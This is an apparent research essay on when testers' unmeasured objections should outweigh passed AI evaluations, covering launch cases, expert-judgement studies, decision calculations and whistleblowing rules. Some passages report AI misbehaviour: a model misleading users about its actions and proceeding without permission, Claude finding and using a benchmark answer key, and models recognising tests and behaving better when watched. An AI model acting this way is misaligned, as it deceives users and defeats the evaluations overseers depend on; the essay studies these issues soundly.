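OpenAI has also cancelled a launch over a model's bad behaviour. In May 2025 it used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but in September 2026 they contributed to its decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. The faults were fairly mundane. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission. It was also less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by cancelling it.

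The hardest part of OpenAI's promise was to block a launch on testers' judgement even when the numbers were good. So far as is publicly known, it has not done this. That is only weak evidence that it has broken its promise, since a company has little reason to announce that it dropped a candidate update because its testers disliked it. A broken promise would be just as hard to detect unless the launch went badly. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that outsiders had no way to verify OpenAI's corrective actions, and asked who had authorised the April update.

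The commercial pressure behind the April decision also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This put testers in a harder position if they had doubts about a feature that brought people back, though it did not break the promise.

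### Google's Bard

Google's staff objected much more bluntly in early 2023, when Google was hurrying to release a chatbot after OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT the previous November. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, drew on interviews with 18 current and former workers. Shortly before the launch, Google asked employees to try the chatbot, Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone killed or seriously hurt. In February an employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

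In March, two people in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which reviewed products against the company's AI principles, formally recommended blocking the release of Bard. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, in Communications Today, cites people who told the New York Times that Jen Gennai, the group's director, then removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the analysis, and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead. She sent the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with guardrails and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

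Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'* later included a similar account of the editing from an anonymous former employee. The employee may have been one of the people who had already spoken to reporters, so the account adds little confirmation.

The people who decided on OpenAI's GPT-4o update knew of the testers' doubts and overruled them. At Google, if the reviewers' account is right, the senior leaders may never have seen that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. An objection can therefore be recorded without reaching the decision makers in the objector's own words. Gennai's defence also shows a gap in the rules, because the reviewers were supposed to identify dangers but, as she understood it, had no right to recommend acting on them.

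Bard is a weaker example of unease set against good results, because its errors were easy to check and a test of factual accuracy could have counted them. Google did score products for release, but it was also considering a lower pass mark for "fairness", its term for reducing bias. Gennai had told her group in December that 80 or 85% might be enough, while child safety still required 100%.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers were right that Bard was too dangerous to release. Some people at Google thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Neither newspaper identified anyone who had come to harm by following Bard's advice, though both articles appeared within weeks of the launch. Google could argue that labelling Bard an experiment and releasing it to a limited group was a reasonable answer to the objection, but the label might not stop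 someone from trusting the scuba advice.

Microsoft's staff had raised broader concerns about a planned chatbot ten months before Bard's launch. They feared it would flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of society. Microsoft released the chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. It soon became notorious for making threats and telling a Times columnist that it loved him. The staff were right to expect trouble, but these incidents did not confirm their particular predictions. A decline in critical thinking would take years to show up and would be hard to trace to one product.

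### GPT-2 and other worries that companies heeded

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is a useful case because the company acted on a worry and then looked for the harm. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". Nobody outside OpenAI had used the model, so there was no record of misuse.

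OpenAI instead released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The smallest came out in February and had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, says the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits. Four outside research groups helped, each studying a different question.

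The results were mixed. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said this made it more cautious. But when Cornell later compared different sizes of the model, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already in circulation. This made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

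By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company acknowledged it could not be aware of every threat.

Nine months without visible misuse counts against the worry, at least for a model of that ability. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but probably not much, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had also released a model called Grover gradually. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as a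 way to create examples for handling more dangerous systems later.

The GPT-2 case shows that delaying a release can produce evidence about the objection that caused the delay. OpenAI's partners studied whether people believed the text, whether extremists could use it and whether software could detect it, all of which were relevant to the original worry. The A/B tests of GPT-4o also exposed a limited number of people to a new model, but they measured how much users liked it, and checking the testers' doubts required measuring something else. A gradual release is therefore a good response to an objection about harm only if someone is looking for the predicted harm.

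Other cases are harder to judge. Google announced Meena, a chatbot similar to Bard, in 2020 but decided it was too risky to release, so nobody can know what effects it would have had. Around the same time, OpenAI's staff argued over whether to let Replika, a companion app, use its technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In 2025 it announced plans to lift the ban. Krueger has since said that some of the harm to chatbot users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

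### The objections nobody hears about

The public is much more likely to learn that a company overruled such an objection if the launch fails, because former staff talk to reporters and the company may publish an explanation. If the launch goes well, everybody forgets the objection, perhaps even the person who made it. The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle Challenger are famous because the launch ended in disaster.

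The distortion can be large. Suppose staff object to 100 launches, the company overrules them every time, and only 10 of the objections prove right. The press reports nine of those 10, because failures attract attention, and two of the other 90. A newspaper reader then knows of 11 objections, nine of which were right, so the objectors appear to be right 82% of the time when the true figure is 10%.

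These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. Google's Responsible Innovation group carried out more than 500 reviews in the year it reviewed Bard, according to OODA Loop. The reporting on Bard describes one of them in detail, but it is not known how many others recommended stopping a product, how often managers overruled them or what happened afterwards. OpenAI's testers may also have felt that something was off about several earlier updates that caused no trouble. If they felt this about every second update, their doubts in April were a weak warning, but if they had rarely felt it before, OpenAI ignored a strong one.

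The filter also excludes cases where a company heeded a sound objection and fixed or cancelled the product, because the harm never happened and there was nothing to report. The known cases therefore can't show whether objectors are usually right. The GPT-4o case is still a clear counterexample to the claim that good evaluations make human judgement unnecessary.

Objections of principle are almost entirely missing from this record. Looking back at failed launches will always favour objections that made a prediction. Flattery embarrassed OpenAI because users complained and some of it was dangerous. If everyone had enjoyed it, a tester who considered it dishonest would have been just as right, but no later event would have shown it.

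When testers object that a model will cause harm, companies could find out how good the testers' judgement is. OpenAI has experts try each new model before launch, so it could record every doubt they raise, including those it overrules, and check a few months later which ones came true. The doubts that didn't come true would be as informative as those that did.

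## Should an unmeasured objection ever outweigh a passed evaluation?

An unmeasured objection that predicts a harm should sometimes outweigh a passed evaluation. A tester who is wrong nine times out of ten can still justify a delay if a bad release would do far more harm than waiting and the tester notices things that the evaluations miss. It is unclear whether testers do notice such things, and research on expert judgement gives some reason to doubt it. An objection of principle needs different treatment.

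### The record of expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing skilled professionals' predictions of what people will do with predictions made by putting the facts of each case into a formula. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, an article about forensic science, describes Meehl's review of twenty studies on subjects including academic performance and parole violations. The formulas consistently beat the professionals. Clinical psychologists responded with what Daniel Kahneman later called "hostility and disbelief".

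Later reviews mostly supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* cites a summary of the same research, which reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies found the professionals' informal methods more accurate. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found only "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. The gap is modest, and many studies found hardly any, but it nearly always favours the formula.

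A more recent trial weakens the case for giving testers a say. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists predicted which of their patients would be free of self-injury after treatment. They were right 63% of the time and a statistical model 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it. The researchers found no evidence that confident therapists were more accurate, or that therapists got better as they treated more patients. A product team could fairly question whether a tester's hunch about a chatbot deserves more weight.

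Testers may even be worse placed than therapists, because therapists find out how some of their patients did, while a tester may never learn whether a doubt was justified.

### Self-interest and representation

Ethical language can also hide other motives, as economists argued in a dispute over cost-benefit analysis, the practice of adding up a policy's expected gains and losses, usually in money. Steven Kelman's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) criticised its use in health, safety and environmental regulation, and held that an action can be right even if its costs exceed its benefits. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a set of replies, three economists at the US Federal Trade Commission answered that regulators could disguise almost any concession to a special interest by saying that it would be degrading to spell out the trade-off.

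The same thing could happen at an AI company. An engineer whose own project would get the companion feature's launch date if the feature were held back might develop ethical doubts about companions. Others may object just because they find the idea embarrassing. A colleague with no stake can check a failed test by rerunning it, but there is no equivalent way to check someone's feeling that something is wrong.

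The three economists, Gerard Butters, John Calfee and Pauline Ippolito, also thought that a democratic government should act as the agent of its citizens. They asked who would do the reflecting, and on whose behalf, if officials settled matters by moral reflection. The staff of an AI company are not representative of its users, and no user chose them. Four reviewers would need a good reason to stop a million lonely people who want to talk to a warm voice in the evening.

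This is a strong argument against giving any single tester a veto, but a weaker one for deferring to the evaluations, because the executives who approve a launch don't represent the public either, and they usually have more money at stake than the tester does. Users' choices should count for a lot when users know what they are choosing, but the complaint about the companion is that some of them may not. The best protection against hidden motives is to ask objectors for reasons that other people can check, and it would be sensible to ask the same of the product team.

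### What the formulas leave out

Meehl's research concerns how to combine information. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl compare the predictions that people and equations make from a given set of data, which can include interview ratings and life history as well as test results. The equations usually do at least as well, but they cannot detect that the data lack something important.

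The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had observed something that was not in any of the scores, rather than weighing the same scores differently from management. Meehl's findings don't count against adding such an observation to the data. If anything, they count against weighing it informally, as OpenAI did. A company that took Meehl seriously would use the record of past doubts to decide in advance how much the next one should count.

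Researchers could check the formulas that beat the professionals against many cases with known outcomes, such as whether a parolee violated parole. They can't check release criteria this way, because no company has launched thousands of comparable models, and the next model may differ in important ways from all the earlier ones. People often choose the pass marks for AI evaluations by judgement. Google's proposed pass mark for "fairness" was an expert's opinion too, expressed as a number.

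### When a measure becomes a target

Any set of tests reflects what its designers were worried about. A tester with no script can find other problems, which is the simplest reason to listen to one. A subtler reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

This can happen without anybody cheating. Suppose a company scores many versions of a model, and real quality accounts for half of the variation in the scores while random error in the test accounts for the other half. If both follow a bell curve, a version that scores *s* points above average has an expected quality of

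*s* × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error) = *s*/2

On average, then, half of the winning version's lead is due to luck. Testing more versions increases both the lead and the amount of it that is due to luck.

Training a model on a score makes the score less reliable than using it to choose between models does. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that are no better, so the error is no longer random. Testers' impressions have an advantage here because nobody has yet trained the model to satisfy them. They would lose it if the company used testers' approval as a reward signal, as OpenAI did with users' thumbs-up ratings.

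### Models that recognise tests

Models can also often tell when they are being evaluated, which is a newer weakness of evaluations. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web research test called BrowseComp, inferred from the oddly specific questions that it was taking a benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also examined models' internal states and found signs that they recognized a test in about 26% of the problems on one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

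*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models can tell evaluations from real use by asking each to classify 746 transcripts. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76 and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The benchmark did not measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

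Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about tests made it misbehave covertly more often, and introducing such reasoning had the opposite effect. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The results may be compatible, since the same paper cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

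This uncertainty remains for Anthropic's newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), examines the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But the report gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers have reason to trust the audit less but don't know how much less.

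Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a way of stating the problem exactly. For any behaviour, they define the evaluation differential as

*ED* = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

where *P*(test) is the rate of the behaviour in test-like conditions and *P*(use) the rate in conditions like ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer will accept up to 10% in use. If other evidence suggests that *ED* is about −20 percentage points, because the model holds back when it recognises a test, the rate in use is 25%. The model has passed comfortably and is well over the limit.

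More testing of the same kind would not reveal this. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove it with two imaginary models. One behaves well in every test-like situation and badly in every real one, while the other behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50% when averaged over an equal mix of situations, so telling them apart requires scoring the two kinds of situation separately.

How much an evaluation is weakened when a model recognises the test depends on what the company wants to conclude. If a model builds a working cyberattack during a test, it can build one, whether or not it recognised the test. An estimate of how often it misbehaves is less reliable. Release committees often want to know whether some kind of deception stays below a limit, and that conclusion is the most at risk, because a model that recognises the test may suppress exactly that behaviour.

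Cheating adds to the uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, uses automated monitoring to look for cheating in its evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the amount detected as a minimum, because the monitor may miss some.

None of this makes the objector right. A model's ability to recognise tests lowers the value of a good score for honesty or obedience, but it has less bearing on whether lonely users will come to depend on a companion, since the companion's voice may be just as warm in a test as at home. Testers also meet the model under test conditions. Their unstructured conversations probably resemble ordinary use more than a benchmark does, but the model may still recognise that it is talking to a tester.

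### Adding a doubt to a good result

How much a tester's doubt should count after a model passes its evaluation depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured, but it is easy to calculate with assumed values.

Suppose that 5% of candidate releases have a serious defect. The evaluations miss 40% of the defective models and pass 95% of the sound ones. Testers object to half of the defective models and a tenth of the sound ones, whether or not the model has passed, so an objection is five times likelier when something is wrong. Out of 10,000 candidates, the numbers would be roughly these:

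| | Candidates | Pass the evaluations | Pass, but a tester objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Sound | 9,500 | 9,025 | 903 |
| Share defective | 5% | 2.2% | 10% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Among models that pass, the odds of a defect are 200 to 9,025, or about 0.022. The objection multiplies these odds by five, to 0.11, which is a probability of about 10%.

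Suppose that a bad release causes 20 times as much loss as a delay, and count the loss from a delay as 1. If the company knows only that a model has passed, the expected loss from releasing it is 0.022 × 20, or about 0.4, so the company should release it. Once a tester objects, the expected loss rises to 0.10 × 20 = 2, and the company should wait. The objection changes the decision even though nine out of ten such objections are mistaken. Delaying all 1,003 models that draw an objection causes a loss of 1,003 but prevents 100 bad releases, which would have caused a loss of 2,000.

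With these error rates, the objection changes the decision only if a bad release does between about 10 and 46 times as much harm as a delay. Below 10, the company should release the model despite the objection. Above 46, it should hold back every model that has passed, with or without an objection, because the evaluations are not good enough for the stakes. Minor features will often fall below the range, and a release that could contribute to a catastrophe may well be above it.

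The sums also depend on the company finding any defect during the delay. If it has only a probability *q* of finding an existing defect, the expected benefit of waiting falls from 2 to 2 × *q*. Waiting is then worthwhile only if *q* is more than about half, and delaying a week has no benefit if nobody investigates the tester's doubt.

The absence of an objection is also mildly informative. Of the models that pass without an objection, 1.2% are defective, compared with 2.2% of all models that pass. But the absence of an objection gives no reassurance if testers have learned to keep their doubts to themselves.

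### Where the calculation fails

The factor of five has to hold among models that have already passed. Suppose testers still object to 250 of the 500 defective models, but 230 of those are among the 300 that the evaluations catch. Testers then object to only 20 of the 200 defective models that pass, and this is a tenth, the same share as for sound models. An objection to a model that has passed would then be no evidence of a defect, even though the testers' overall record would look as good as before. This could easily happen if testers and evaluation designers come from the same teams and worry about the same things.

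If testers instead caught 80% of the defective models that the evaluations missed, an objection would raise the probability of a defect to about 15%. A company should therefore prefer testers who are good at finding defects that its evaluations miss, even if their overall record is worse.

Several objections may also come from the same source. Two independent objections, each with a factor of five, would raise the probability of a defect to 36%. But if the second tester objected after reading the first one's complaint on Slack, the probability might still be close to 10%.

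Companies also probably don't know how reliable their testers are. In the example, an objection justifies a delay only if it is at least 2.4 times as likely for a defective model as for a sound one. Testers who object to half of the defective models and a quarter of the sound ones don't meet that threshold, because their objection raises the probability of a defect only to about 4%. An objector's confidence is a poor substitute for a track record, judging by the therapists in the self-injury trial.

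But not knowing how reliable a tester is differs from knowing that the tester is useless. Suppose the company thinks its testers are equally likely to be as good as in the table or to be useless, objecting to a random tenth of all models. Averaging the two possibilities gives a factor of three and a probability of about 6%, which is still just enough for a delay. If useless testers would instead object to a random half of all models, the probability is under 4% and the company should release the model. So even a rough count of how often testers object is useful, and it takes almost no effort to collect.

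The other inputs are no more certain. A company can't easily know that its evaluations miss 40% of defects, because it may never hear about some of the ones they miss. The calculation is mainly useful for making people say what they believe. A manager who wants to overrule a tester has to argue that defects are rarer, the tester less reliable or the damage smaller than the calculation assumes, and colleagues can then ask why.

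An objection of principle doesn't fit into the calculation because it isn't evidence of a hidden defect. Someone could put in a 10% chance that the reviewer who calls the companion deceitful is *morally* right. But they would then need to state how many launch delays it is worth to avoid deceiving a million lonely people, and picking that number already means taking a side in the moral dispute.

### Values without a common scale

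Philosophers call values incommensurable when they share no unit of measurement. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes this from incomparability, where nobody can rank the options at all. People often confuse the two. A committee might be certain that being honest with a suicidal user matters more than half a point of retention, yet have no idea how many points it is worth. On Chang's account, if not all values share a unit, cost-benefit analysis can't accurately value everything. This counts against using a single overall release score, but a committee can still make reasoned decisions without one.

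The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a harder case, in which someone chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains this "small improvement argument" and the main replies to it. Donald Regan thinks one option is always better or the two are equal, though people may be unable to tell which. John Broome attributes the difficulty to vagueness, since "better" has borderline cases just as "bald" does. Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

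A release committee could test the argument on its own decisions. Suppose its members are torn between the warm companion and a plainer one that never pretends to care. An analyst then corrects the warm version's retention figure from 8% to 8.5%. If the two options had been exactly balanced, the extra half point should decide the choice. If the members are still torn, they probably weren't treating honesty and retention as amounts of the same thing, and measuring retention more precisely won't help them choose.

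Even so, incommensurability supports the objection less than it seems to. On one theory of rational choice, called maximisation, a choice is justified if it is not worse than any other. If honesty and companionship are incommensurable here, launching the warm version is then as justified as cancelling it. To show that the launch should be stopped, the objector needs a stronger claim, for example that the duty not to deceive outranks any amount of benefit. Chang calls this trumping and identifies it with the most extreme forms of deontology. Moderate deontologists think a duty prevails only until the benefits become large enough. An objector who takes the moderate view must therefore consider evidence of the benefits, such as whether the companion prevents suicides.

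Maximisation has a known flaw, which is that a company could make a series of permissible updates and end up with a worse product than it started with. It might replace its honest companion with the warm one because neither is worse, then a year later replace the warm one with a slightly worse version of the honest one for the same reason. Broome answers that an earlier choice should bind the chooser until the chooser disowns it. That is a good reason for a company to record why it overruled an objection, so that somebody notices when it later acts on the opposite principle.

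In another of Raz's examples, which is closer to the companion, many people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship, so the indignation doesn't show that companionship is worth more. A reviewer could similarly argue that a company charging for simulated affection misunderstands what affection is. Chang replies to such arguments that people who would never sell a friendship might gladly buy one if they could, which suggests that they do compare the two and rank friendship above money.

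Defenders of cost-benefit analysis think these objections miss the point, because someone has to choose. James DeLong asked readers to compare two pollution rules. One would keep a single asthmatic from having to leave town but eliminate 1,000 jobs, while the other would spare 1,000 asthmatics and eliminate one job. Appealing to a right to clean air treats the two rules alike, even though the choice between them depends on the numbers. In the same set of replies, the economist Robert Solow suggested that anyone who dislikes "willingness to pay" should read it as "willingness to sacrifice", since money is only a convenient way to keep track of what people give up.

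Refusing to weigh things up does not avoid the trade-off. If the company drops the companion, some people will have nobody to talk to at night, and the reviewers who objected should be prepared to defend that. But that doesn't mean retention or any other available figure measures what is at stake. Solow accepted that certain ethical or political principles may override whatever the analysis can capture, and the Federal Trade Commission economists did not want analysts to report only a final result. They wanted decision makers to know what they were trading away and to answer for it. Someone who objects on principle could accept that and still win, if the company has no good reply to the charge of deceit and the benefits are not large enough to excuse it.

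The choice of metric can settle a dispute before anyone argues about it. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) describe comparing different things by a common metric as "a mode of power". Once a product team measures success by retention, the companion looks good and the reviewers seem to have no data. Espeland and Stevens also see political stakes in calling something incommensurable. A reviewer who says honesty cannot be measured is trying to take the decision away from the product team. That may be justified when the issue is deceit, but the reviewer still has to persuade colleagues who notice only a friendly voice that people like.

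## What can staff do with an objection that reports no violation?

Employees who fail to talk their colleagues out of a launch can still use the company's reporting channel, go to a regulator, start a petition, refuse to work on the product or resign. Reporting suits whistleblowers, who suspect wrongdoing or danger. The reviewers who fear that users will depend on the hypothetical companion feature, or who call it deceitful, aren't accusing anyone of breaking a rule. OpenAI would accept a report about dependence. A report about deceit doesn't clearly fit any company's published policy or whistleblower law, unless the objector can find a written rule that the feature breaks.

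### OpenAI's reporting policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct is a breach of the law or company policy, or a danger to health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Staff can report such a concern even if nobody has broken a rule and they have no measurement, as long as they reasonably believe it deserves more attention. The policy also encourages them to speak up about something that "feels off", as the GPT-4o update did to its testers, but it explains this as a possible violation or a serious risk to health or safety.

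OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary discussions about research, products and launches. Anyone who finds that uncomfortable or ineffective can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line. Compliance tracks the report and discusses it with experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or pass the report to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance therefore decides whether an objection to a launch reaches the directors this way.

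In its review, Compliance checks only whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It does not check whether they decided well, and OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation. Under the policy, employees who dislike a decision should ask themselves whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

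A review like this might have helped Google's staff in 2023, if senior leaders really never saw the recommendation to block Bard. It might have done little about the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI launched it knowing of the testers' doubts. The testers' best chance would have been to point out that nobody had measured flattery. An objector who uses this policy should therefore name a specific thing that the decision makers don't know, rather than just repeat that the decision is wrong.

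The narrow scope makes sense because compliance staff have no special insight into companion chatbots, and if they reopened every disputed launch they would become a second release committee with less expertise than the first. But it means that an employee who reports a disagreement gets little response. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. The part of the policy on safety concerns sets no deadlines. Compliance promises to follow up and to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, which could be weeks after the launch. On the ladder of standing, the objector is heard and recorded, but has no right to a written answer with reasons or to a hold.

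The charge of deceit barely fits the policy. A safety concern has to involve a risk of harm, but this reviewer thinks feigned affection is wrong even if it harms nobody. The reviewer could file a report under one of the policy's examples, a model producing misleading outputs that could cause harm, but would then have to argue about harm instead of their actual objection. Compliance could also close the report as soon as it learned that the product's leaders had heard the argument about deceit and rejected it.

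The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, criticised an earlier, three-page version of the policy. OpenAI says it was already revising the policy when the criticism arrived. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new 13-page version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and finds that it at least partly meets 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also notes that the policy has no appeal process, that it leaves unclear whether Compliance is independent of the lawyers and executives, and that a court might not enforce the promise against retaliation. Of these gaps, the lack of an appeal matters most to an ethical objector, who is likely to disagree with the review's outcome for the same reasons they disagreed with the launch.

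### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic published a much narrower policy in December 2025. Both that policy and the February 2026 version cover only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and leave everything else to other policies. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. That exception is sensible because the officer also approves releases. But the Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks and has no rule about feigned affection, so the companion's critics would have no breach to report.

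Staff could raise such an objection through a less formal channel. On its transparency hub, Anthropic lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, the anonymous channel for breaches, and a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. Either objection to the companion could probably go to the forum. Anthropic promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation in all three, but on the hub it mentions no duty to reply to a forum post or to consider it before a launch.

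Anthropic has also promised to monitor how well its reporting policy works through internal and external reviews. AIWI believes Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to commit to this publicly. AIWI would like companies to publish how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous and how often retaliation follows. Those figures would be more informative than the wording of a policy. Counting the reports that allege no violation would also be useful, because if there are none, staff may have learned not to bother filing them.

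In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. In December 2025 AIWI counted four major AI companies, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, that had published no policy or only fragments of one. Microsoft's frontier framework says staff can report concerns about AI governance through the company's existing channels, with the option of anonymity. This covers more kinds of concern than Anthropic's policy, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular response. xAI's framework mentions protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but the companion is not such a threat. Unpublished policies could in theory be better than OpenAI's, though AIWI doubts it.

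Using any internal channel carries some risk. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and rewards whistleblowers. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had first reported internally. So had the whistleblower in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC:

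(0.95 / 0.05) / (0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3

The two figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Someone who goes straight to a regulator may stay anonymous, so the employer doesn't know whom to punish. These whistleblowers also mostly alleged financial crimes, and a manager has less to fear from an employee who thinks a chatbot is too affectionate, and perhaps less reason to retaliate.

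### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bans retaliation against employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report either a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk with much the same figures as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and, like the framework, counts only harm from a single incident. An AI companion that deceives people or gradually makes them dependent meets neither description.

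SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI does not explicitly promise the monthly updates or quarterly briefings in its policy, though it may provide them in practice. But OpenAI appears to open its channel to all staff, not only those with safety jobs.

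Objectors in California may do better with ordinary law. The state's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected breach of any state or federal law. Since January 2026, the state's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial wherever a reasonable person might think they are human. The reviewer who calls the invented companion deceitful would have a violation to report if it let users believe they were talking to a human, but probably not if it disclosed that it was an AI and then professed its love.

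The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and since August 2026 that has included breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as staff. Its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it. In the EU appendix to its own policy, OpenAI says it also protects good-faith reports even when it is unclear how the law applies.

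This gives the companion's critics a better argument in Europe than in California. The AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. A lawyer could argue that a voice designed to keep lonely people subscribing does one or the other. But both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The reviewer who fears dependence might meet that condition with evidence, while the reviewer who objects to deceit would again have to argue about harm. Going to the press is riskier than going to a regulator, because EU law protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the danger to the public is imminent.

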